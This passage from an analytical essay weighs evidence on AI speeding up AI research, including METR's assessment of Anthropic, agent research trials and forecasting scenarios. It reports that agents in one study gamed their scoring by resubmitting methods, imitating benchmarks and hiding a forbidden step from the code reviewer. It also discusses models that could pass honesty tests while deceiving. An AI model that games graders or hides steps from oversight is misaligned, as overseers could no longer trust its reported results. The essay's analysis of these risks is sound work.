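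A more serious problem is that the comparison is with the original authors, who spent months on their papers and used far more GPU time. Nobody gave human researchers who were new to the question the same six days, and many competent ones would probably also have failed to write an acceptable NeurIPS paper. Kirgis and colleagues reply that they asked for an answer to only one question from each paper, and that the reviewers objected to the choice of experiments, not to their number.

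Some of the failures look like poor project management, which better software or training might fix. After the pilot runs, the researchers asked Claude Fable 5 to improve the set-up, but this had little success. They also repeated the alarm project with GPT-5.6 Sol and OpenAI's own agent software. This agent did better in that it used real data. But it spent its $3,000 in just over two days, mostly on trying out hypotheses, and had little left to test the best one properly. Its paper also made no new contribution.

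Newer models have since replaced both of these. Claude Opus 5.5 has almost three times the compute multiplier of Opus 4.8 on TasteVal, and Kirgis and colleagues planned to repeat their test with stronger models and more papers. Even so, Opus 4.8 almost matched the best human experts on TasteVal, where it had a clear metric, but failed badly when it had to decide for itself what would answer the question. Although the tests differ in other ways too, the slower scenario predicts this kind of gap.

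### Ten failures with benchmarks

Another experiment with Opus 4.8 had a much better outcome. Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, asked agents to train ten kinds of bad behaviour out of small open models. The behaviours included deception, sycophancy, power seeking and making claims that a source doesn't support. For each behaviour, five agents worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. Each agent read the literature, wrote a short paper on its method, trained the model for about 30 minutes on one GPU and sent it to a separate program for scoring. All five could see one another's code and results.

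The agents substantially reduced all ten behaviours. For each one, the top-scoring method also worked on a benchmark the agents had never seen, and the method Chen and colleagues selected for further testing kept its gains on models 1.8 to 4.7 times larger. The selected method also did better than no training in almost all conversations in which another AI tried to provoke the behaviour.

These problems could be scored because people had prepared them. Each already had public benchmarks, which Chen and colleagues checked before using, and a new method took about half an hour to train. The agents optimized three to five benchmarks at once, and the score was the geometric mean of the improvements. A method that closed 80% of the gap to perfect behaviour on two benchmarks but only 10% on a third would score 40%, and one that left any benchmark unimproved would score zero. Another check rejected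 methods that made the model significantly worse at general tasks. The design of the grader made a large difference, because when agents optimized only one benchmark, the methods they found did not generalize.

Chen and colleagues also collected 30 ideas from 28 researchers, who had worked on AI safety for 2.5 years on average and had up to eight hours to develop each idea. The best agent method beat the best human idea on all seven behaviours for which the researchers had proposed one. Chen and colleagues don't treat this as a direct comparison, because the researchers couldn't revise their ideas after seeing a score, and because the best agent method came from about 150 scored methods per behaviour, compared with about four scored human ideas.

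Thirty runs that began from a researcher's idea also did no better than thirty in which the agents chose their own direction. Research direction may still matter, because people had already made the most important choices by picking the ten behaviours and the benchmarks. Once those were in place, trying many methods quickly mattered more than starting with a good one.

Chen and colleagues caught agents cheating in 2.4% of 1,601 attempts and excluded those attempts. The agents had resubmitted the same method to get a higher score by chance, imitated the benchmark in their training data, or hidden a forbidden step from the program that reviewed their code.

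### Research inside the laboratories

In September 2026, OpenAI announced that it had an automated research intern, meaning a system that works under human direction and can complete clearly specified research tasks, including some that would take an experienced person several days. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) says that people still set priorities and decide which ideas and results to pursue. High-level planning remained a tiny share of OpenAI researchers' use of agents.

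The agents also needed human intervention at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours. That fits the word "intern", but it means a laboratory can't leave thousands of such agents to work alone.

OpenAI says success rates generally rose between January and July at several task lengths, but Naam reads the company's chart as flat. Agents could have improved even if the rates stayed flat, because the chart groups tasks by how long they would take a person, and researchers may delegate harder tasks of the same length as agents improve. OpenAI reports that researchers now delegate more high-level work. An AI classifier judged which tasks had succeeded, and the chart leaves out tasks whose outcome was unclear, which probably excludes many that depend on judgment.

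Anthropic reports faster progress on what it calls open-ended tasks. Claude's success rate on these, as judged by another copy of Claude, reached 76% in May 2026, up 50 percentage points in six months. In one case, a routine upgrade had started crashing tens of thousands of training jobs. Claude found the cause in about two hours, a task that would normally have taken a person two to three days. The task was open-ended in the sense that the engineer didn't know the answer in advance, but the answer was easy to check because the crashes stopped when Claude fixed the right setting. Open-ended tasks like this one don't test the skill that was missing in the shadow evaluations.

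Anthropic has also tested research judgment more directly, using 129 moments when a researcher working with Claude had taken an unhelpful detour. It showed models the work up to then and asked what they would do next. A copy of Claude that could see how the session ended then chose between the model's suggestion and the researcher's. It chose Opus 4.5's suggestion 51% of the time in November 2025, and Mythos Preview's 64% of the time in April 2026. Because the test only used moments when the researcher had chosen badly, it doesn't show that Claude has better judgment than researchers in general. The increase is still encouraging evidence that models are getting better at small decisions within a project. The agents in the shadow evaluations failed to make a larger decision, which was to abandon a project's whole approach.

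### Will safety research fall behind?

Research that makes models more capable often has a clear measure of success, such as lower loss or shorter running time, but safety research often doesn't. If AI learns fastest on work that can be graded well, capabilities might improve much faster than the methods for keeping models under control.

*Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) describes the worst outcome of having each generation of AI do the research needed to make the next one safe. Even an AI that isn't trying to sabotage the work could produce convincing results with serious errors that neither people nor other agents notice. The laboratory would then be confident that the next system was safe when it wasn't. This is worse than finding no solution, because a laboratory that knows it has failed can stop.

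Chen and colleagues' results count against a simple version of this argument. Their agents got a score for each safety method after about half an hour of training, whereas a laboratory may wait weeks for a full-scale run to learn whether a new training method is better. In an early trial on a production model, Claude Sonnet 5 trained an unfinished version of Opus 4.8 with only about 2,400 examples, and the result scored close to the released model on the ten behaviours. Much of Greenblatt's work with agents was also on safety projects. The agents completed straightforward pieces that would take a person between a day and a few weeks, and he expected them to manage many weeks of well-specified safety research soon.

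Capabilities research also includes decisions that nobody can score easily, and the alarm project failed just as the one on personality traits did. Capabilities and safety research therefore both include some work that is easy to check and some that isn't, and the easily checked parts of safety research could speed up as soon as any other research.

The asymmetry is more convincing for errors that remain after all this graded work. A laboratory that chooses a bad training method will usually find out, because the next model will be less useful than expected. But if it wrongly concludes that a model is honest, the model may keep passing every honesty test the laboratory has, and people may learn of the mistake only when the model deceives someone who relied on it.

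## How much has AI already sped up AI research?

Agents that fail at running a whole research project can still save researchers time. The best evidence of how much comes from Anthropic, which let METR examine its internal data from 12 August to 29 October 2026. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) concludes that the company is probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025. METR is very uncertain about this estimate and would not be surprised if the true speedup were closer to 1.3 or 3 times.

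### What METR saw and what it could publish

METR's staff held about 15 interviews at Anthropic. thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* lists the data METR could use, including benchmark scores for unreleased models, records of training compute and algorithmic efficiency, headcount, spending on AI agents, and internal surveys. Anthropic withheld a few items it considered too sensitive, and the interviews excluded some topics. METR took no payment, though Anthropic supplied free tokens.

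METR wrote a report of about 100 pages. Anthropic had the right to redact anything not already public, and it removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. METR could still publish its main conclusions and say where they depended on redacted material. It acknowledges that readers therefore have to trust its judgment far more than they should have to on a question this important.

Most of the METR staff on the project believe the doubling is real, though the staff still disagree among themselves. According to uncutnews' *Die Entwicklung der KI schreitet immer schneller voran*, which reprints METR's summary in German, METR initially thought a clear acceleration would be surprising, because research has diminishing returns and depends on growing compute. A finding that goes against the investigators' expectations deserves somewhat more trust, especially when outsiders can't check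 it.

### From a steeper line to a progress multiplier

The main evidence that METR could publish is that the scores of Anthropic's models have been rising faster on AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. METR estimates that scores have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

This ratio compares progress now with progress in the past, so it is not yet a progress multiplier, which would compare progress now with what it would be without AI help. Anthropic might have sped up for other reasons, such as a new training method that people discovered.

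METR guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration, and says it is confident that training compute did not start to grow faster. A rough calculation can combine these two claims. It sets Anthropic's pace of progress before October 2025 to 1, and assumes that half of that progress came from growing training compute and half from better software. This split is a reasonable starting point because Cunningham and colleagues estimate that chips and software efficiency both roughly tripled each year.

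| Source of progress | Before October 2025 | October 2026 without AI help | October 2026 with AI help |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Software | 0.5 | 0.68 | 1.4 |
| Total | 1 | 1.18 | 1.9 |

The total rose by 0.9, of which AI contributed 0.72 and other causes 0.18. AI therefore made overall progress about 1.6 times faster than it would have been without AI (1.9 divided by 1.18). Training compute contributed no more than before, so the whole increase came from software, and AI made software progress about 2.1 times faster (1.4 divided by 0.68). If AI already helped somewhat before October 2025, both multipliers are higher.

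The distinction matters for comparisons with AI 2027, whose multipliers cover only software progress. thezvi considers METR's result several months ahead of that scenario, but the scenario's takeoff supplement assumes a multiplier of 5 in March 2027. A multiplier of about 2 in October 2026 would have to grow 2.5-fold in five months to match it.

### Was Anthropic slow before?

A ratio of slopes can be high because the second slope is steep or because the first is shallow. uncutnews includes METR's own warning that Anthropic's early growth may have been unusually low. If early growth was actually a third faster than measured, the same recent progress would give a ratio of only 1.4.

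METR got the same figure when it included models from all developers, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR suggests the difference may exist because Anthropic's earlier scores understated its progress, or because its models are less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models.

Epoch AI's public index also shows a steadier trend. The best score rose from 150 for GPT-5 in August 2025 to 167 for GPT-6 Astra in September 2026. That is about 16 points a year, compared with the rate of about 14 that Epoch AI had measured since September 2024. If every leading laboratory had doubled its pace in October 2025, the best score should have risen much faster.

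*Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, by Todd, suggests one possible explanation for the jump in Anthropic's scores with Claude Mythos Preview: the company had been behind on the index and caught up. For example, the best models in the world might gain 15 points a year, while a company that used to gain 12 is 8 points behind. If that company catches up within a year, it gains 23 points, or 1.9 times its old pace, even though the best models improve no faster than before.

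Catching up can't explain continued rapid growth once a company reaches the front. Outsiders can't test Anthropic's newest models, but The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that METR saw results for three unreleased models that finished training between July and October. The system card for Claude Haiku 5.5 (the document that a laboratory publishes about a new model's abilities and risks) had reported an acceleration of 1.7 times. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) explains that METR got a higher figure because it added the unreleased models. So the growth apparently had not slowed by October, and the public index would not yet show all of it.

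The estimate also depends on METR's choices in the analysis. Bot Mutiny gives a range of 1.1 to 2.9 times across the alternatives, and at the low end there would be almost no acceleration to explain.

### Other causes

METR thinks causes other than AI probably played a large role in late 2025, when the acceleration began, and that AI's share grew later. Reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, are plausibly one such cause. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (April 2026) compared several curves by how well each predicted data not used to fit it. It found strong evidence of acceleration in three of four measures of capability and attributed the acceleration to reasoning models. People developed that approach, and a laboratory that adopted it could improve its models faster for a while even if AI did nothing to help its researchers.

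Todd suggested that the steeper line could also be due to an unusually large increase in Anthropic's training compute. Mythos cost about five times as much to use as earlier models, so it was perhaps about five times larger. Such an increase might have brought future gains forward, but the faster pace would not last. This explanation now looks less likely, because METR says training compute grew no faster than before.

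Sceptics also pointed out that Anthropic's total spending on compute had grown even faster than its capabilities. METR's statement answers only part of this objection. The total covers serving customers, running experiments and running AI agents, as well as training. Serving more customers doesn't directly improve the next model. Running more agents is a way of using AI for research, so any gain from it counts as AI's contribution. Experiment compute is harder to classify, because human researchers with more chips can test more ideas without any help from AI. The published findings don't show how much of the acceleration came from extra experiment compute.

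### Progress on tasks that a grader can score

METR's estimate covers well-specified tasks, and AECI consists of such tasks. Chan and Huamani report in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* that METR cautions that the acceleration might be limited to tasks that a program or a language model can grade and not extend to "messy" tasks that are harder to define.

In the slower scenario, we would expect faster progress on these tasks in particular. If AI helps researchers build more training environments and better graders, scores on checkable tasks could rise twice as fast while research judgment improves at its old rate. The doubling is therefore good evidence that AI speeds up the part of AI development that graders can measure, but weak evidence about the rest.

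The error could also go the other way. METR says AECI has sometimes grown more slowly than models' real-world effects. A model that goes from completing most of a job to completing all of it may gain only a few points, but its user no longer has to supervise it. METR also saw signs that some growth rates had risen further in recent months, which a single line through the whole year would partly hide.

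### Why a twelvefold gain doesn't make a company 12 times faster

Anthropic's employees report much larger gains. In informal Slack polls, those who used the company's most capable internal model said it made them about 12 times as productive on average. The Indian Express notes that this was double what staff had reported a few months earlier with Claude Mythos 5.

METR treats these answers as very weak evidence, because people gave them with little effort and because one person's gain is not the same as a gain for the whole company. It also has reason to distrust self-reports, because experienced developers in its 2025 trial felt faster with AI but took 19% longer to finish their tasks. *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025) presents this result as part of METR's work on early warnings. Those developers used much weaker models than today's, so AI may well save time now, but people still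 have to guess how long the work would have taken without it.

The guess is especially hard for work that people would not otherwise have done. If Claude takes ten minutes to build a researcher an interactive chart that would have taken two days by hand, the researcher can truthfully report an enormous speed-up. But without Claude, the researcher would probably have looked at a table of numbers, because the chart is useful but not worth two days of work.

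Even if AI makes each researcher faster, the company's research as a whole speeds up by less. By Amdahl's law, the tasks that AI doesn't speed up limit the overall gain. Researchers also have to share the same chips, and when two of them find different fixes for the same problem, the next model may need only one.

Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* guesses that if staff really did their work 4 times as fast, AI progress would be about 1.75 times as fast. Each doubling of the speed of labour would therefore multiply the pace of progress by about 1.3. If that relationship held, a twelvefold gain in the speed of labour would make progress about 2.7 times as fast, and the 1.6-fold speedup in progress calculated above would need staff to work only about 3 times as fast. So METR can reasonably say that the interviews and surveys are consistent with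 AI doubling the pace of progress, even though a twelvefold gain is much larger than a doubling.

Redwood Research did not believe the fourfold figure. Its own low-confidence guess was about 1.55 times, and it thought well-informed Anthropic employees would say something closer to 1.5 than 4. If the fourfold figure had been right, Redwood would have shortened its median forecast for automated coding from four years to about 1.3. METR's finding is close to the rate of progress that Redwood associated with the fourfold figure. Someone who shared Redwood's reasoning would therefore have to shorten their forecast considerably, unless they attributed most of the acceleration to other causes.

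The amount of code can be measured without relying on anyone's impression. In the second quarter of 2026, Anthropic's contributors each merged about 8 times as much code per day as in 2021–2024. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher giving his own opinion, finds that if each line is as useful as before, coding agents alone more than double what a researcher produces in all the standard economic models he tries.

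In a simple version of this calculation, a researcher's output grows with the square root of the amount of code, so 8 times as much code gives 2.8 times the output. If output grows with the cube root, it doubles. Kwa notes that others at METR disagree with him and that only Claude checked his mathematics. The weak point is the assumption that the new code is as good as the old. Anthropic itself says that the eightfold figure almost certainly overstates the real gain in productivity. If only half of the code is as useful as before, the square-root formula gives 2 instead of 2.8. By Redwood Research's relationship, even doubling researchers' speed would raise the company's rate of progress by only about a third.

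### Anthropic's own estimates

Anthropic's public statements on its acceleration became stronger during 2026, and METR thinks that at least one of them was too cautious.

In its February 2026 Risk Report, Anthropic argued that Claude Opus 4.6 and weaker models posed very little risk of catastrophe from automated research. It relied partly on a staff survey. In a review published in May, METR (2026) criticized the survey's small sample, framing and coarse answer options, and found that Anthropic had counted a missing answer as a "no". METR also objected that the argument overlooked the possibility of a large acceleration before full automation. It still agreed that the risk was very low, but for other reasons, including its own tests of the model.

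In the public version of its August Risk Report, Anthropic acknowledged that AI was speeding up its research considerably, but put the factor below 2. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares this with the private version that METR read, in which Anthropic's central estimate was just below 2. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but considered it plausible that the overall factor exceeded 2. METR calculated from figures in the private report that one leading indicator implied a factor of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have informed readers better than "less than two".

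The public wording was true of the central estimate, but it left out how close that estimate was to the threshold. According to Boston 25 News' *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, METR concluded that the public report "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring".

In September, the system card for Claude Opus 5.5 did not report a sustained doubling. thezvi gives the card's estimate as at least 1.5 times. The Haiku 5.5 card raised the figure to 1.7, and METR's report in November raised it to 1.9. Much of the rise over these few months could come from adding newer models to the same calculation rather than from a rapid acceleration.

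According to Redwood Research, Anthropic uses the factor of 2 as its threshold for "dramatic acceleration" in assessing the risks of automated research. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the models of 15 July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought they might plausibly have crossed the company's early warning threshold already. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, wrote that from her reading of the report and Anthropic's policy, the threshold for dramatic acceleration appeared to have been crossed.

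Whether progress has crossed a twofold threshold depends on which kind of speedup is measured. In the rough calculation above, AI makes all progress 1.6 times faster and software progress 2.1 times faster, while total progress from all causes is 1.9 times the old rate. The uncertainty around each figure is much larger than its distance from 2. A company deciding whether it has crossed such a threshold therefore has a lot of room for interpretation.

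Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish replied to METR on the day it published, in a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He said that many of METR's conclusions matched his own and that AI was speeding up Anthropic's research by an amount that was hard to determine. He promised a report in the following weeks with the company's own analysis, including where it stood against its Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets its safety thresholds.

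### How much research does Claude lead?

Anthropic also publishes an R&D Automation Index, which estimates how much of its AI research Claude "leads" under human supervision. The share rose from under 1% in February 2026 to 26% in August. Anthropic's own models rated the work, so some or all of the rise could come from a change in how they rate it.

This index and the progress estimates measure different things. If Claude did 26% of the work instantly and the rest took as long as before, Amdahl's law would give a speed-up of only about 1.35 times. Most of the acceleration must then come from people doing the other 74% faster with Claude's help, or moving to more valuable work. Anthropic's staff likewise told METR that AI speeds up research mainly by assisting people, and much less through fully autonomous contributions. METR saw some signs that autonomous contributions would soon matter more.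 But according to McCandlish, METR also concluded that AI can't yet, by itself, make the most important contributions to training a model.

Benjamin Todd, quoted by thezvi, forecasts that Claude will lead Anthropic's internal research by mid-2027, and that nearly full automation is plausible by the end of that year. The two published endpoints, 1% and 26%, aren't enough to support a precise date. A straight line through them reaches 50% in about February 2027 and 100% a year later, whereas an S-shaped curve reaches 90% in about February 2027. Both curves assume that the remaining work is as easy to hand over as the first quarter was. If Claude took over the most checkable work first, progress should slow as the index rises.

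### Will the acceleration continue?

METR looked for anything that might prevent further progress over the next 12 months, including limits on algorithms, training compute, experiment compute and data. It saw no evidence of a significant bottleneck in any of these, so it concludes that there is a significant risk of even faster acceleration.

METR has little confidence in the finding. Its view of several bottlenecks changed more than once as Anthropic supplied more detail, and Anthropic redacted the underlying analysis, so outsiders can't see how close any of the limits might be. METR's list also omits research judgment. A shortage of good graders for open-ended work could be partly a shortage of data, but it might do little to slow a company's rise on an index of well-specified tasks.

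An intelligence explosion would require the pace of research to keep rising. If coding agents save researchers half their time and then stop improving, the company will keep its higher speed but won't get any faster. The increase from 1.7 to 1.9 doesn't establish that the pace will keep rising, since both figures come from the same short period and are very uncertain. METR's observation that some growth rates have risen recently is more relevant, but outsiders can't examine that evidence in detail.

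### The redactions

Brinsa complains that the public received METR's verdict without the evidence. McCandlish accepts that the redactions make METR's work harder to check, but he defends them because the details are commercially sensitive and could show other companies how to go faster, which would increase the risk METR is worried about. The second reason is serious, since a public explanation of what speeds up research at one laboratory would be useful to every other. But it applies equally to evidence that would have weakened METR's conclusion, and a reader can't tell whether Anthropic removed evidence that supported the conclusion or evidence that weakened it.

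thezvi thinks METR implies that the redacted evidence is stronger, and supports the journalist Kelsey Piper's suggestion that Congress subpoena Anthropic. METR is more cautious, saying that much of the redacted evidence has several plausible interpretations and that its researchers and Anthropic's are unsure how to combine them.

Anthropic also had interests on both sides. It was preparing to sell shares to the public, and investors might welcome evidence of rapid progress. Its chief executive was also calling for the industry to slow down, and a finding that Anthropic had crossed its own threshold could bring new obligations. METR found the August report too cautious, which counts against the suspicion that Anthropic was exaggerating its acceleration, at least at that time.

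No other laboratory has published a comparable outside assessment. OpenAI made its own measurements of its research intern, and they cover the tasks its agents complete rather than how fast its models improve. RAND, an American policy research organization, found in October 2026 that there is no systematic reporting on the automation of AI research. Without such reporting, nobody can say whether Anthropic's doubling is typical, or whether the company was unusually slow before and has now matched its competitors' speed.

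## What observations would tell the scenarios apart?

If every leading laboratory doubled its pace, that would be weak evidence for either scenario, because both include a doubling. By Amdahl's law, a laboratory that automates half of its research and gets that half done almost instantly works twice as fast, and then gets no faster. A laboratory at the start of an intelligence explosion would also work twice as fast for a while, before reaching five times and then 25 times its original pace.

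*What Indicators Should We Watch to Disambiguate AGI Timelines?*, an essay from early 2025, describes a slow path and a fast one. In the slow path, AI speeds up the people looking for new ideas "by only a factor of two", and agents keep struggling until well past 2030. But Greenblatt's agents had already done months of software work by spring 2026, so a scenario can match the measured speed-up and still be wrong about much else.

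### How far one observation should move an opinion

Bayes' rule gives the size of the change:

new odds = old odds × likelihood ratio

An observation's likelihood ratio is its probability if an explosion is beginning, divided by its probability if graders limit progress. If a doubling by late 2026 had an 80% chance in both cases, the ratio is 1, and seeing the doubling favors neither scenario. If an observation has a 60% chance in an explosion and a 30% chance otherwise, the ratio is 2.

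| Probability of an explosion beforehand | After an observation equally likely in both scenarios | After one twice as likely in an explosion | After five independent observations of that kind |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 20% | 33% | 89% |
| 50% | 50% | 67% | 97% |
| 80% | 80% | 89% | 99% |

A single observation with a ratio of 2 won't convince a sceptic, but five independent ones bring a sceptic's and a believer's estimates close together. Five readings of one company's benchmark index are not independent, so they are closer to one observation than to five. A fair test must also be able to count against the explosion scenario. In the 60% and 30% example, someone who starts at 50% should drop to 36% if the observation fails to appear.

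How much an observation surprises forecasters is a poor guide to how strongly it favours one scenario over the other. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, thezvi reports that Kokotajlo had given only about a 4% chance to benchmark trends accelerating as they did, and that Greenblatt had expected a speedup of 1.15 to 1.3 times this year. The acceleration should make them distrust their old forecasts, but it favours an explosion only to the extent that it was less likely under the slower scenario than under an explosion.

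### Would new data settle the argument?

*When AI Builds AI* (Toner, Beers and colleagues, 2026) concludes that new data may not resolve the dispute, because each side's assumptions can explain evidence that seems to contradict its view. The paper reports on a closed workshop on automated AI research that Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) held in July 2025 with people from AI companies, government, academia and civil society.

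One example is that models struggled to operate a mouse and keyboard. People who expect slow progress take this as a sign of limited general intelligence, while those who expect fast progress blame the software that connects the model to the computer and think performance will catch up once that software improves. The two sides also disagree about what it means when AI takes over a larger share of research tasks. Those who expect fast progress think this will speed up the automation of the rest, while those who expect slow progress think AI is using up the tasks that are easy to describe and assess, and that progress will soon stall.

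METR's report on Anthropic tested CSET's conclusion. Kokotajlo, Lifland and their colleagues brought their forecasts forward after reading it. Naam accepts in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that Anthropic has sped up, but says much of the gain came from catching up with the leaders. He also cites the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who find that faster growth in spending and other inputs appears to explain much of it. The report therefore did not bring the two sides closer to agreement.

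CSET's conclusion is still too pessimistic, because explaining away a result can imply a testable prediction. If poor software explains AI models' trouble with mouse and keyboard, better software should quickly fix it. People also revise their forecasts. In 2025, Kokotajlo and Lifland moved theirs to later dates, and in 2026 they moved them to earlier ones. Redwood Research attributes Greenblatt's higher probability of full automation partly to several models in a row that exceeded his expectations. But all three already took an intelligence explosion seriously, so the evidence changed their timelines more than their views of how research works.

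The conclusion is strongest for obstacles that nobody has reached yet. Toner and colleagues arrange AI research in levels, with engineering at the bottom, then running experiments, then proposing them, and strategy and leadership at the top. Full automation requires the skills at the top, and evidence about those skills may arrive only shortly before full automation does. In January 2026 they knew of no benchmark for either of the top two levels. TasteVal now covers part of proposing experiments, and the shadow evaluations test whether an agent can direct a small project.

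### Six observations

The most useful observations are those on which the scenarios disagree in advance.

| Observation | If an explosion is beginning | If graders limit progress | Latest reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does progress keep accelerating when compute growth is held constant? | Each year is faster than the last | The pace rises once, then stays level | Anthropic's pace rose about 1.9-fold. Training compute doesn't explain it, but experiment compute might |
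| Does hiding the metric hurt newer models less? | The gap closes | The gap stays or widens | Without the metric, Opus 5.0 kept 48% of its compute multiplier and Opus 4.5 kept 41%, on four tasks |
| Does taste on slow, large experiments grow as fast as on small ones? | At about the same rate | Much more slowly | No published measurement |
| Do agents pass blind expert review of open-ended work? | Regularly, and soon | Rarely, even with sound engineering | Experts rejected both papers in the shadow evaluations, but knew that AI had written them |
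| Do agents produce methods with no precedent? | Increasingly | Mostly where a checker exists | None in 540 TasteVal submissions, and none from the human experts |
| Do skills without graders keep pace with benchmark scores? | Yes, perhaps after a delay | No, and the gap grows | Agents' work inside OpenAI and Google lags far behind benchmark projections |

METR compared only two periods, which is enough to show that the pace rose, but it takes at least three to show whether it keeps rising. Outsiders may soon have a better series. thezvi reports in *AI #197* that OpenAI has published the perplexity of its base models over time and proposed it as a measure of progress. Perplexity is validation loss on a different scale. If laboratories published it with their training and experiment compute, anyone could check whether each year's gain was larger than those inputs explain. But perplexity is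 among the easiest quantities in AI research to grade, so even a steep improvement would be compatible with the slower scenario, in which progress is limited by what can be checked.

The hidden-metric comparison is far too small to detect a change from 41% to 48%. A convincing answer needs many more tasks and several generations of models.

A laboratory could use its own records to measure AI's taste on large experiments. It could collect ideas that looked good in small runs, ask successive models which of them held up at full scale, and compare the models' rate of improvement with the rate on TasteVal. Until someone does this, compute allocation is a rough substitute. Toner and colleagues suggest tracking how much compute a company gives to experiments designed mainly by AI and how much to those designed mainly by people. A company that gives scarce chips to AI's ideas shows that it trusts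 AI's taste, because it wastes compute if that trust is misplaced.

A blind review would be more informative than the shadow evaluations if it included papers by capable people who were new to the question and had the same six days. The reviewers' verdicts would also have to stay out of training, or agents could learn to please reviewers without doing better research.

A lack of inventions by AI agents is weak evidence for the slower scenario. In *Automating AI Research*, Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, argues that the field rarely needs radical ideas and that most progress comes from scaling up a system, seeing what breaks, fixing it and scaling again. He expects AI to be able to improve itself this way, though more slowly than if it also had new insights. An explosion could therefore begin before agents invent anything. Agents producing unprecedented methods in AI research, where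 no proof checker can guide them, would be much stronger evidence for an explosion than the lack of such methods is against one.

### Benchmark tasks and real tasks

Naam has the most detailed evidence on whether ungraded work keeps pace with graded work. OpenAI and now Google DeepMind have published how often their models succeed at internal tasks of a given length. Naam estimates that Google's models succeed 80% of the time on tasks that take about nine minutes, and OpenAI's on tasks that take about 16 minutes. He raised OpenAI's figure to allow for ambiguous or impossible requests and faulty tools. Projections from the models' ECI scores are roughly six hours for Google and nine for OpenAI, or 41 and 33 times longer.

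Part of this gap comes from how people measure task length. METR's benchmark uses the time a generally skilled programmer would need, and a specialist in the field can be up to ten times faster. Correcting for the full factor of ten leaves a three- to fourfold gap.

A large gap that stayed the same size would only delay an explosion. A hundredfold difference is about seven doublings, which would take 28 months at one doubling every four months. The growth rate matters more than the size of the gap. Naam finds that OpenAI's figure grew far more slowly between June and October than the projections did. This is good evidence for the slower scenario, though it covers only four months at one company, and researchers may have delegated harder tasks as the models improved.

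Other signs from the end of 2026 are more anecdotal. In *AI #196*, thezvi reports that Anthropic used Claude to shorten its proof of the Riemann Hypothesis from 17.4 million lines to 76,000, and calls AI "remarkably bad" at writing. A program can easily grade the shortening of a proof but not the quality of writing. A week later he judged GPT 6.2 Astra more intelligent than before but less useful in many ways, and kept using Claude Opus 5.5 for most of his work. The slower scenario predicts this kind of gap between scores and usefulness, but one user's impressions of one model are weak evidence.

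### Experiments on the feedback loop

Ho and Whitfill propose experiments that would measure how much software progress comes from better data and how much a shortage of compute holds researchers back.

Existing studies of the role of data compare published models, whose developers often changed the algorithm and the data together. A laboratory could separate the two effects by training a 2023 algorithm and a 2026 algorithm on data from each of those years, then measuring how much compute each of the four combinations needs to reach the same score. If the newer data accounted for most of the reduction in compute, Ho and Whitfill would probably consider a software intelligence explosion less likely.

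They add that AI could improve the data itself by filtering it, writing more varied problems and building training environments. An employee of an AI company told the CSET workshop that he was using internal AI tools to generate about a thousand such environments, far more than he could have made alone. The result would therefore favour the slower scenario only if the valuable data had to come from people or the outside world.

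Ho and Whitfill suggest measuring how much compute matters by giving researchers randomly chosen compute budgets and comparing how much they discover. Whether the loop sustains itself could depend on the size of this effect. Their estimates of r, the return to research, mostly exceed 1, the threshold for a self-sustaining loop. But with a fixed stock of chips, and under a standard assumption about how labour and compute combine, r has to be multiplied by 1 − ε, where ε is the percentage by which research output rises when compute grows by 1%. They put ε at about two-thirds, which cuts every estimate of r to about a third of its value and puts all of them below 1.

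That value of ε comes from how AI companies appear to divide their budgets, and a randomized trial could measure it directly. Suppose r is 1.5 before the correction. The loop then sustains itself if ε is below one-third, that is, if doubling a researcher's compute raises output by less than 26%. If doubling compute raised output by about 59%, ε would be two-thirds, and progress on a fixed supply of chips would slow. An explosion would then fail for lack of chips, even if the problem of graders had been solved.

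A trial that varies compute over a narrow range might not show whether there is a limit to how much AI labour can speed up software progress, which is the most important difference. *Will compute bottlenecks prevent a software intelligence explosion?* works through a version of the substitution formula in which unlimited AI labour makes software progress at most about 30 times faster. With an elasticity of exactly 1, there would be no limit. Yet if labour and compute start out equally important, doubling compute raises output by 40% with the 30-fold limit and by 41% without it, a difference too small to detect in any realistic trial. Cutting compute to a hundredth would leave about 6% of the output with the limit and 10% without it, so the trial has to include very small compute budgets.

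Few human researchers would agree to work with a hundredth of their chips, but agents could take their place in the trial. A TasteVal run with Claude Opus 5.5 cost $282, so a hundred such runs would cost less than $30,000. The trial would also measure how agents' research depends on compute, which matters because an intelligence explosion would depend on agents rather than people.

Ho and Whitfill also suggest taking algorithms that work in small training runs and testing them in large ones. If most keep their advantage, laboratories can explore ideas with little compute, which would favour an explosion. If most lose it, extra researchers will soon be waiting for chips. In the data from Whitfill and Wu's earlier study, labour substitutes well for compute if small experiments are enough, but the two become very strong complements if researchers need experiments near the size of the largest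 models. Testing an algorithm at that size requires a frontier training run, so only a few companies could finish the study Ho and Whitfill suggest. They don't expect experiments to settle the question by themselves.

### What forecasters expect

Forecasters give dates for different events, so their numbers are hard to compare.

| Event | Definition | Forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Automated coder | A leading company would rather lay off all its software engineers than stop using AI for coding | Mid-2028 (Kokotajlo's median in April 2026) |
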